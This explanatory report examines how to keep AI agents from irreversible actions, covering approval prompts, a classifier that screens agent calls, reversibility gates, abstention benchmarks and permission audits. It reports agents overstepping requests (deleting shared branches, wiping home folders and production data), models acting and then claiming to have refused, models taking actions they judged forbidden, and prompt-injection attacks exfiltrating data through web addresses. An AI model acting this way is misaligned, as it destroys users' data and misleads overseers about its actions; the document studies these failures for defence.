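A person's approval should cover one exact call, including its target and all its arguments, because people's requests are often vague. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log in which the agent chose a command the user had not approved. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only those on the user's own machine, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

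The request for approval should also state the consequences. People can easily approve "Delete this volume?", but most would stop if the request read "Delete the volume holding the production database, whose newest backup is three months old?" The service has to supply these facts, because an agent that has confused staging with production would describe the volume wrongly.

However, people may stop reading approval requests if they get too many. Parkinson and colleagues, like many others, mention a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from the same Anthropic post, which John Hughes published on 25 March 2026. The post mentions it in passing and gives no sample size or period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

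Neither number proves that people are careless. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests more closely. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another design, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

An experiment by Anthropic is much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session, and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

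In the worked example, a check this weak is worse than none. With a catch rate of 13.6% and a penalty of 1 for checking, checking first is worth about 4.2, compared with 4.5 for acting at once. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own databases might do better, but they would have to do considerably better for such prompts to offer much protection.

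### Letting software approve

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, a language model that judges each risky call before it runs. In the March version, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass flags suspicious calls, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. After three blocked calls in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

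The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that it missed, which would have brought the combined total to 943, or 89.6%. Adding an ordinary approval prompt to the classifier would have interrupted everybody to block about half a percentage point more of the dangerous commands.

That 89% applies to commands designed to look dangerous. The March version did somewhat worse on real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise a command that overwrites the shared history. Like the agents, the classifier mistook a vague request for permission to do something specific.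 It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, too few for false alarms to change the worked example much.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because a model graded the harm.

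Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. That advice is sensible if such requests are rare enough for people to review them carefully. The classifier is most likely to help people who would otherwise approve everything or turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

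Some actions can be blocked without judging whether the user consented. For example, auto mode never approves sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Blocking everything without a known undo

A gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a tool call before it runs. *POLAR* tests one of the strictest designs, which blocks any call with no known way to undo it. Before each call that would change something, the gate uses its declared relations between tools to look for a complete series of recovery steps. The score of a series is the score of its weakest step. If there is no complete series, or its score is below 0.80, the gate blocks the call and the user receives a standard refusal.

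The cancelled flight from the earlier example would pass with a declared loss of 0.15 and a score of 0.85, but would fail with a declared loss of 0.25. The gate doesn't try out the recovery steps, so a mistake in the declared relations could let an irreversible call through.

*POLAR* reports results for six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each combination of model and business had 150 attempted runs. The gate raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped the four weakest models on airline tasks but hurt the two strongest, and it lowered the reward for five of the six models on shop tasks. Some of the larger changes were:

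| Model | Business | Reward without the gate | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Airline | 0.291 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 8B | Airline | 0.351 | 0.462 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Airline | 0.660 | 0.541 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Shop | 0.455 | 0.213 |

Even the gains may have nothing to do with reversibility. In a further test on airline tasks, the software accepted only exact inverses as recovery steps. Nobody had declared any inverses for the airline, so the gate blocked almost every change. The reward for Qwen3 8B still rose by 0.087, about the same as the full system's gain of 0.080 in that round of tests. A weak agent that often changes the wrong booking may score better if it changes nothing.

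In the shop, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may be entitled to request. This probably explains much of the lost reward. Reward doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented, and a company might accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for fewer disasters. But *POLAR* provides no evidence that the gate would lead to fewer disasters. The lack of a known undo is a good reason to check a call more closely, but not to refuse it automatically.

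### Which calls should a gate hold?

Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that holds a call for approval instead of refusing it. It holds any call in classes R2 to R4, meaning every change the agent can't exactly reverse. It also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate treats every call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

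Waghmare and Sufi applied this gate to recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Malicious instructions had been planted in 949 of the runs, and 47 of these attacks succeeded. They could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of the 47. They compared their gate with one that holds every write and another that holds only calls with severe effects.

| What the gate holds | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
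|---|---|---|
| Calls with severe effects | 9 | 1,087 |
| Every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Calls that aren't exactly reversible, with tracking of what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The perfect score depends on treating web visits as possible disclosures. In all 11 of the extra cases, the agent fetched a web page, and a page's address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, their gate held 18 attack actions, the same number as the simple rule. The stricter treatment is reasonable, but a simple rule with the same exception for web visits might have done as well.

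Sorting calls by reversibility also didn't save people any work. The gate made about 1.6 requests per ordinary run, nine more in total than the rule that held every write. Holding the right call achieves little if the reviewer approves it without reading it. If reviewers were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers, they would have refused only about four of the 29 attack actions.

Waghmare and Sufi also simulated saving a copy of a private file before the agent added to it. This made the change exactly restorable, so it no longer needed approval. Saving copies removed 15 approval requests, but 14 of them came from runs with planted instructions. A gate that allows reversible changes may therefore allow some that the user never wanted, although the user can restore the file afterwards.

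The replay can't show what would have happened after a pause. A real agent might have tried another route, and a real attacker might have planned for the gate.

### Do models hold back on their own?

Developers also try to make models careful. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to consider how reversible a harm would be. It says a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, called for more confidence before an action with expensive or irreversible side effects. Both are close to the reasoning in the worked example, but models don't reliably follow it.

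*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one but refuse or ask a question in the other, for example because two records contradict each other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models got 80.6% of the tasks right where they should act, but only 59.1% where they should hold back.

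About half of the pairs involved changing something, and the other half involved only providing information. Liu and colleagues found that when refusing was correct, the models refused almost equally often in both groups, 63.0% and 62.0% of the time. As a group, the models were no more cautious when their actions would have consequences. This is discouraging, though it doesn't directly test how they treat irreversible actions, because some changes can be undone.

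Some failures came from doing things in the wrong order. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. Checking the new booking first would have done no harm, and software could enforce that order by blocking the cancellation until the agent had secured another seat. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, models acted and then claimed to have refused. A company should therefore check the log of actions instead of relying on what the agent says it did.

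More capable models won't necessarily be better at holding back. Newer Claude and Gemini models scored 13 and 22 percentage points higher on this than older ones, but newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families became better at acting and worse at holding back. These differences between families suggest that holding back depends on how developers train the models. The scores are out of date because developers have since released stronger models.

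Models can also correctly classify an action as forbidden and still be more likely to choose it than the alternatives. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open-weight models 60 scenarios in which an action was possible but against the stated policy. They asked each model to judge the action, and separately measured how likely it was to choose that action over the alternatives. In 16 scenarios, Qwen3 32B correctly judged that the action should be blocked but was still more likely to choose it. Mistral Small did the same in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

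To find out why, Chen and colleagues changed the models' internal activity. Changes that pushed a model's judgement strongly towards "block" had little effect on its choice of action. At every strength tested, they had less than 11% of the effect of changes aimed directly at the choice. But putting the word "BLOCK" into the model's input shifted its preferences strongly. A company that asks a model whether an action is safe should therefore make sure that the answer reaches the agent, or better, that software stops the call when the answer is no. The models tested were fairly small and chose from a list in a simulated workspace, and their policies concerned matters such as consent and authorisation, not irreversibility in particular.

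A much stronger model shows a similar gap. In its June 2026 system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them, so better recognition of danger would not be enough to prevent such actions.

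OpenAI also tests for destructive behaviour, and its system card for GPT-5.6 has sections on avoiding accidentally destroying data and on asking users for confirmation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, OpenAI also warned in the card that the model could assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. Users still lost data. The investor Matt Shumer reported that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac with a command that bypasses the Trash.

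OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including making unauthorised transactions and losing data, in realistic browsing and office settings. This is encouraging, but a company deciding whether to give the model access to its only database also needs to know how often the model still makes such mistakes and how the company's own systems differ from the test.

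OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 deletions as honest mistakes and said there had been only a handful. The Decoder explains that the model tried to change a setting that identifies a temporary folder and accidentally wiped the user's entire home folder. This happened in full-access mode, without a sandbox to limit which files the model could reach. In response, OpenAI directed users towards safer permission modes and added safeguards. A sandbox that excluded the home folder would have protected those files even if the model didn't notice its mistake and nobody read an approval prompt.

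## How can an action set be audited for one-way doors?

Sandboxes, gates and approval prompts protect only against actions that somebody thought of beforehand. A company can find most of these actions in an audit by listing the agent's permissions and diagramming the states they lead to.

### Listing what the agent can do

The audit should start from credentials, not tools, because the PocketOS agent used a token from a file unrelated to its task. The auditor searches for credentials everywhere the agent can read, including environment variables, configuration files, saved logins and open browser sessions, and adds those of any other agent that the audited agent can instruct. The auditor then looks up what each service lets a holder of each credential do, which may be more than the credential's owner intended.

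Waghmare and Sufi want the record of each action to identify the affected state, the principal's authority, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which recovery works. Suppose an agent looks after one storage volume and one snapshot, which is a saved copy of the volume. Its record might look like this:

| Action | Effect | Inverse | What the inverse needs | Who holds the inverse | Undo window |
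|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume | Removes the live data | Restore the volume | A snapshot | The agent | While the snapshot exists |
| Delete the snapshot | Removes the copy | Create a snapshot | A volume | The agent | While the volume exists |
| Create a snapshot | Adds a copy | Delete the snapshot | A snapshot | The agent | No limit |
| Restore the volume | Brings the live data back | Delete the volume | A volume | The agent | No limit |

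If the agent deletes the snapshot and then the volume, it has nothing left to restore from. Someone who checked the table one row at a time would miss this, because the agent holds all four inverses.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, argue that a single scale from reversible to irreversible leaves out other properties that matter. Two additions to a counter give the same total in either order, but repeating one changes the total. Deleting a file twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but it matters whether the deletion comes before or after somebody else's edit. An auditor could usefully add two columns, one for whether repeating the action changes anything and one for whether the agent can check with the service that the action happened. If an agent loses its connection halfway through a deletion and can't check, it doesn't know whether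 the file was deleted.

### Drawing the states

A directed graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Here each point is a state and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The volume and its snapshot have four possible states:

| Current state | Delete the volume | Delete the snapshot | Create a snapshot | Restore the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and snapshot | Snapshot only | Volume only | – | – |
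| Volume only | Neither | – | Volume and snapshot | – |
| Snapshot only | – | Neither | – | Volume and snapshot |
| Neither | – | – | – | – |

The auditor then looks for groups of states that can all reach one another, which mathematicians call strongly connected components. An action that leads out of a group is a one-way door, because if there were a way back, the states before and after the action would belong to the same group.

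The three states with at least one copy of the data form a group because the agent can get from any one of them to any other. For example, it can go from "volume only" to "snapshot only" by creating a snapshot and deleting the volume, and it can return by restoring the volume and deleting the snapshot. The agent cannot leave "neither". Two arrows lead to that state: deleting the volume when there is no snapshot, and deleting the snapshot when there is no volume.

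Deleting the volume is therefore a one-way door in one state and easy to reverse in another, so no single label for the tool can be right. If the label is "reversible", the agent may destroy the only copy. If it is "irreversible", the agent has to ask permission for deletions it could easily undo.

Planning researchers have shown that finding a reverse plan can be very hard in general, but an auditor can check a graph of this size by hand. For larger graphs, standard algorithms find the groups in time proportional to the number of states and arrows. The number of states grows quickly, though. Twenty items that can each be present or absent have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion. An auditor can keep the graph small by including only things that affect one another's recovery. For example, the volume's graph would include its snapshots and the key that encrypts them,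 but not the company's calendar.

### One graph for the agent and one for everyone

The auditor draws the graph twice, first with only the actions available to the agent, then with everyone's. If an administrator can recover the volume from an off-site copy, the second graph has an arrow from "neither" back to "volume only", and all four states form one group. The two doors appear only in the agent's graph, so they are asymmetric permissions. Without the off-site copy, they would appear in both graphs.

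Adding people's rights to the graph adds arrows and never removes any. If the agent has a way back in its own graph, that way back is therefore also in everyone's, which leaves three possibilities for each of the agent's actions:

| In the agent's graph | In everyone's graph | Who can reverse it | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way back | Way back | The agent | Whether the right to reverse lets the agent do other damage |
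| One-way door | Way back | Only someone else | Whether that person will do it in time |
| One-way door | One-way door | Nobody | Whether to withdraw the permission or put a gate in front of it |

The graph of everyone's actions overstates what can be reversed, because it treats everyone as available and willing to help. Under the conditional rule, the auditor should include only the people and companies that have agreed to carry out a reversal. That rule would have excluded Railway's staff in April 2026. The graph also includes other people's destructive actions. If an administrator deletes old copies every Friday, an action that can be reversed on Thursday may be irreversible by the weekend.

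Some arrows in the graph represent changes that happen without anyone acting. If the provider discards its off-site copy after 30 days, "neither" splits into two states, one with the off-site copy and one without, and the first becomes the second when the 30 days end. Reaching that deadline is the one-way door, not deleting the last local copy, so the auditor has to check that the undo window is long enough, as the conditional rule requires.

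An action can also become irreversible when an outsider responds to it. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier that responds to a company's offer before the company withdraws it. The company can cancel the offer but not what the supplier has already done. An auditor should mark any delivery to an outsider as a one-way door unless there is good reason to think nobody will act on it.

The graph shows only whether each action is a one-way door, whereas relative reachability measures the size of each loss. A one-way door that costs a dollar looks the same on the graph as one that ends the business, so the auditor has to add the size of the loss.

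### Closing the doors

The company can make "neither" unreachable by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete snapshots and letting it delete the volume only while a snapshot exists. The first change alone would still let the agent delete a volume that has no snapshot, and the second alone would let it delete the volume and then the snapshot.

With both changes in place, an agent that starts with only a volume can do nothing except create a snapshot. After that, it can delete and restore the volume any number of times.

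Creating the first snapshot is now a one-way door for the agent, because it can no longer delete the snapshot. An administrator can, so the graphs show an asymmetric permission. The snapshot only takes up some storage, yet the original reversal rule would forbid the agent from making this backup, which is another reason to prefer the conditional rule.

A company that wants the agent to tidy up old snapshots could let it keep both kinds of deletion but forbid it to delete the last copy. The three states with data then still form one group, and the agent has no one-way door. But this works only if the service checks for another copy and deletes in a single step. Otherwise, one agent could see the snapshot and delete the volume while another sees the volume and deletes the snapshot, destroying the data even though both followed the rule. Trofimov and Novikov list such conflicts between independent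 agents over a shared resource among eight recurring failures in agents' use of tools. Withdrawing snapshot deletion from every agent avoids this particular conflict.

### When the snapshot is out of date

A volume's data usually keeps changing after a snapshot is taken. If the agent took the snapshot on Monday night and deletes the volume on Thursday, restoring the snapshot brings back Monday's data without any later changes.

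| Snapshot at the time of deletion | What the agent can restore | Is the deletion a one-way door? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the volume | Today's data | No |
| Taken on Monday | Monday's data | Yes |
| None | Nothing | Yes |

A rule that only requires a snapshot would therefore let the agent lose three days' work. To make the deletion exactly reversible, the company has to stop new changes, take a snapshot and confirm that the snapshot is complete before deleting the volume.

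A less strict company could set a maximum age. If customers make 240 bookings a day at an even rate, a one-hour limit means losing at most about ten bookings. This is compensation rather than exact restoration, so someone has to decide that the loss is acceptable.

Taking a new snapshot can also destroy data. Suppose the service keeps only the latest snapshot, and the agent has corrupted the volume without noticing. Its next snapshot replaces the last good copy with a bad one. "Create a snapshot" is therefore a one-way door in this service, even though it sounds like the safest of the four actions. Keeping several snapshots prevents this if somebody notices the corruption before the last good one expires.

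### Rights that change rights

In the graph so far, the agent's permissions stay the same. But some agents can change permissions, for example when they set up accounts for new employees, and a permission can be hard to take back.

Many companies manage access through roles. A role is a bundle of permissions, such as "engineer" or "billing", and people get the permissions by becoming members. Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer (1999), in *The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles*, set out rules for who may change the membership. They use two separate relations:

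`can_assign`(administrator's role, condition, roles it may grant)

`can_revoke`(administrator's role, roles it may withdraw)

The condition is about which roles the recipient already has. For instance, a project's security officer may be allowed to add only people who are already in the engineering department.

In Sandhu and colleagues' examples, each administrator can usually withdraw the same roles it can grant. They expect this to be common but don't require it. An onboarding agent could therefore be allowed to add staff to the billing role but not to remove them. If it adds the wrong person, that person can use the role until someone else withdraws it. Shutting the agent down wouldn't help, because under this model an administrator's grants stay in force after the administrator loses its own role.

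*Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies* (Armando and Ranise, 2010) gives an example in which a manager may remove people from the engineer role, which carries permission to edit, but none of the listed rules lets anyone add people to it. If those were the only rules, removing the wrong engineer would be a one-way door, because nobody in the company could restore that person to the role.

Even when the lists of roles an administrator can grant and withdraw match, the administrator may be unable to undo a withdrawal, because conditions apply only to granting. Combining two examples from Sandhu and colleagues shows this. A project's security officer can make someone either a production engineer or a quality engineer on the project, but only a more senior administrator can give one person both roles. Suppose Cathy has both, and the officer removes her from the project with one command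 that withdraws them along with her basic project role. All three roles are on both of the officer's lists, but the officer can give back only the basic role and one of the others.

Withdrawing a role can also have less effect than it appears to. If Bob is both a production engineer and a basic engineer on the same project, removing the basic role leaves him with its permissions, because production engineers inherit them. An auditor should therefore compare what people can do before and after the removal, not just check that the command ran.

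### Searching for every route to a right

If rights can change, the auditor also needs to know which rights the agent could eventually obtain. Researchers call this reachability analysis. *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, by Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues, studies whether a group of administrators could ever give a user a certain role. It also studies availability, which includes whether a group of administrators is unable to remove a user from a role. An auditor could use availability analysis to find grants that nobody can take back.

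Reading the rules is often not enough, because the order of events matters. Gupta and Sandhu (2021), in *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy*, describe a rule that lets an administrator give a graduate student access to room 1.02 only if the student doesn't have access to room 2.01. A student who gets access to room 1.02 first can still get access to room 2.01 later, because all graduate students belong to a group, and another rule lets an administrator give access to room 2.01 to a group that theirs inherits from.

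Sasturkar and colleagues connect this kind of analysis to AI planning and show that reachability is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, they and others have found restricted kinds of policy that a computer can analyse quickly. A company can make its audit easier by keeping the rules simple, for instance by giving agents no right to grant roles.

### A limit on any audit

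A famous result from 1976 shows that no method can answer the question for every system. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described access rights as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell holds rights such as "read" or "own". A command checks that certain rights are present and, if so, changes the table. For example:

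if *owner* has "own" over *file*, add "read" over *file* to *friend*'s row.

Commands can also delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. The safety problem is to determine whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

Harrison and colleagues proved that this problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine out of access rights. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The construction works as follows:

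1. Each square of the tape is a row in the table, and each row "owns" the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The rights that a row has over itself record the symbol on that square. The row that the machine is currently reading has one more right, which records the machine's internal state.
3. Each step of the machine becomes a command that checks these rights and changes them. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates a new row.
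4. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that could always tell whether that right will appear could also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians had already proved that no algorithm can do the latter.

The result rules out a single method that works for every system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026), citing a textbook by Bishop, says the construction was deliberately artificial and relied on conditions that real systems don't meet. Harrison and colleagues also show that the problem is decidable if commands cannot create anything, though the algorithm may be very slow. According to *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013), Lipton and Snyder soon found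 a more restricted system in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

The most useful restriction on an agent is to withhold the right to create users, roles or service accounts. The agent can then reach only a finite number of states, so a search of them will eventually end.

In their 1976 paper, Harrison and colleagues also suggest removing trusted users from the table before testing. If the owner of a file can share it with anyone, the answer to the safety question is trivially that the right can spread. An auditor who wants to know what an agent could gain by itself should likewise leave out the administrators who could give it more rights. Those administrators belong in the second graph, which shows who can repair the damage.

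A partial search is still useful when an exhaustive one isn't possible. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes software that looks for a sequence of commands that would leak a right. Anyone can check a sequence it finds by following it, but if it finds none, a longer one may still exist.

### How far to trust the labels on tools

An auditor with hundreds of tools to classify will want to use existing labels. The most common ones are the annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A post on the protocol's own blog by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four that concern behaviour:

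| Annotation | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may remove or overwrite something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | It is safe to repeat the call with the same arguments | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with the world outside its own system | True |

None of these annotations covers how to undo an action, what conditions the undo requires, who may run it or how long it will work. An account-locking tool would have the same annotations whether or not the agent could unlock the account.

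"Destructive" also doesn't mean irreversible. The post advises authors to set `destructiveHint` to false for tools that only add things. Sending an email adds a message and removes nothing, so an author who followed this advice could reasonably mark it as not destructive, even though it can't be undone.

The annotations are called hints because a tool's author may be mistaken or dishonest, and the standard requires software to distrust them unless they come from a trusted source. In a random sample of servers from the official MCP registry, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no annotations. Missing annotations default to cautious values, but the official post says that software varies in how strictly it applies these defaults. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source programs that connect agents to MCP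 tools have no approval step in their default setup, so even an accurate "destructive" label would not make them stop and ask.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the annotations leave out. They used a fixed rule to convert the annotations into their five classes. For example, the rule treats a read-only tool as R0 and any other tool that deals with the outside world as R4. They then compared the results with the classes in their registry of 536 tools. The classes differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

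The annotations and the registry agree on about 75% of tools, but most of that agreement comes from tools that only read data. Among the 178 tools that the registry classes as changing something, the annotations gave the same class for 83, or 47%. They could never give R2, because no combination of hints means that an action can be compensated. For 20 tools, a company relying on the annotations would have skipped an approval that the registry's class required. The annotations marked ten of these as read-only, although the registry classed them as irreversible. For another 41 tools, the company would have asked for an approval that the registry's class did not require.

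The registry isn't a reliable answer key, however. Only 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched it, and the agreement varied greatly between classes:

| Class in the registry | Tools reviewed | Same rating from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 |
| R2, compensable | 18 (two left unrated) | 5 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 |

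The reviewer gave a more pessimistic rating to 30 of the 31 tools that the registry called exactly restorable. These labels matter most to an auditor because they would let an agent change things without asking. The disagreement doesn't show who was right. Sufi co-wrote the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one proposal was wrong because it classed a browser search tool as having no effect, when the tool can write its results to a file.

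An auditor could reasonably use labels to decide what to examine first, and believe a warning more readily than a reassurance. A company that runs both the tools and the agent's software can also add its own labels. For example, the `_meta` field of an MCP tool could hold the inverse, its holder and the undo window. Ordinary software will ignore these entries, so the company's own gate would have to read them.

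### Restore drills

A label or a line in a table records what somebody expects to happen. The way to find out is to perform the action and try to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a claim of restorability needs a recovery path that someone has verified and that protects later work. A drill could go like this:

1. Make a test copy of the system with the same roles and settings as the real one.
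2. Perform the action with the agent's credential.
3. Make an ordinary change afterwards, as a colleague might.
4. Alert the person who is supposed to reverse the action, who does so with their own credential.
5. Check that the mistake is gone and the colleague's change is still there, and record the time since step 2.

Step 3 matters because several undo commands in Waghmare and Sufi's experiments restored the original state by erasing newer work. Step 4 checks whether the person still works there, still has access and can find the instructions. Timing only the restore command would have missed nearly all the delay at PocketOS.

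The test copy should also be about as large as the real system. At 100 megabytes per second, restoring 10 gigabytes takes less than two minutes, but restoring two terabytes takes five and a half hours.

One successful drill is weak evidence that an undo is reliable. In the previous section's worked example, undoing mistakes was better than checking every action first if the undo worked more than about 74% of the time. An undo that works only 74% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 5% of the time, so it takes around ten successes in a row to be fairly confident that an undo works more often than that. Even then, the drills test only the repair, because everyone involved knows that something is wrong. To test whether people would notice a mistake, a manager has to plant a harmless one in the test system without warning the people who watch it.

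A company can test the gate on an irreversible action by having the agent request the action in a test system and checking that the gate stops the request. It can't hold a restore drill, because the action can't be undone.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit goes out of date when the agent's permissions change or when the services and tools it can use change. Railway added an undo window to `volumeDelete` without renaming the operation, and a provider could just as easily shorten one. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description can stop matching its code simply because no one updates the documentation.

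A company should therefore repeat the relevant part of the audit after any of these events:

- The agent gains a credential, a role or a tool, or can instruct another agent that has one.
- A tool or service has a new version.
- Somebody changes a setting for backups, versioning, retention or encryption.
- The person responsible for a reversal leaves or changes jobs.
- A drill fails, or an agent does something that wasn't in the graph.

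Adding one tool can change the audit result for others. A tool that reads private files may be harmless until the agent also gets one that sends messages. The official MCP post makes the same point about security, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

Adding users or roles can also invalidate a result. Armando and Ranise point out that an analysis for 1,000 users and 150 roles may no longer hold once either number changes, and they propose a method whose results hold for any number of each. A company without such a method should rerun the analysis whenever it adds a role.

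Software can do much of this by saving the list of permissions each night and reporting any changes. But some conditions change too fast for any audit to track. For example, a volume that has a snapshot less than an hour old at noon may not have one at two. The audit can establish that deletion is safe only with such a snapshot, but the gate has to check for one immediately before each deletion.
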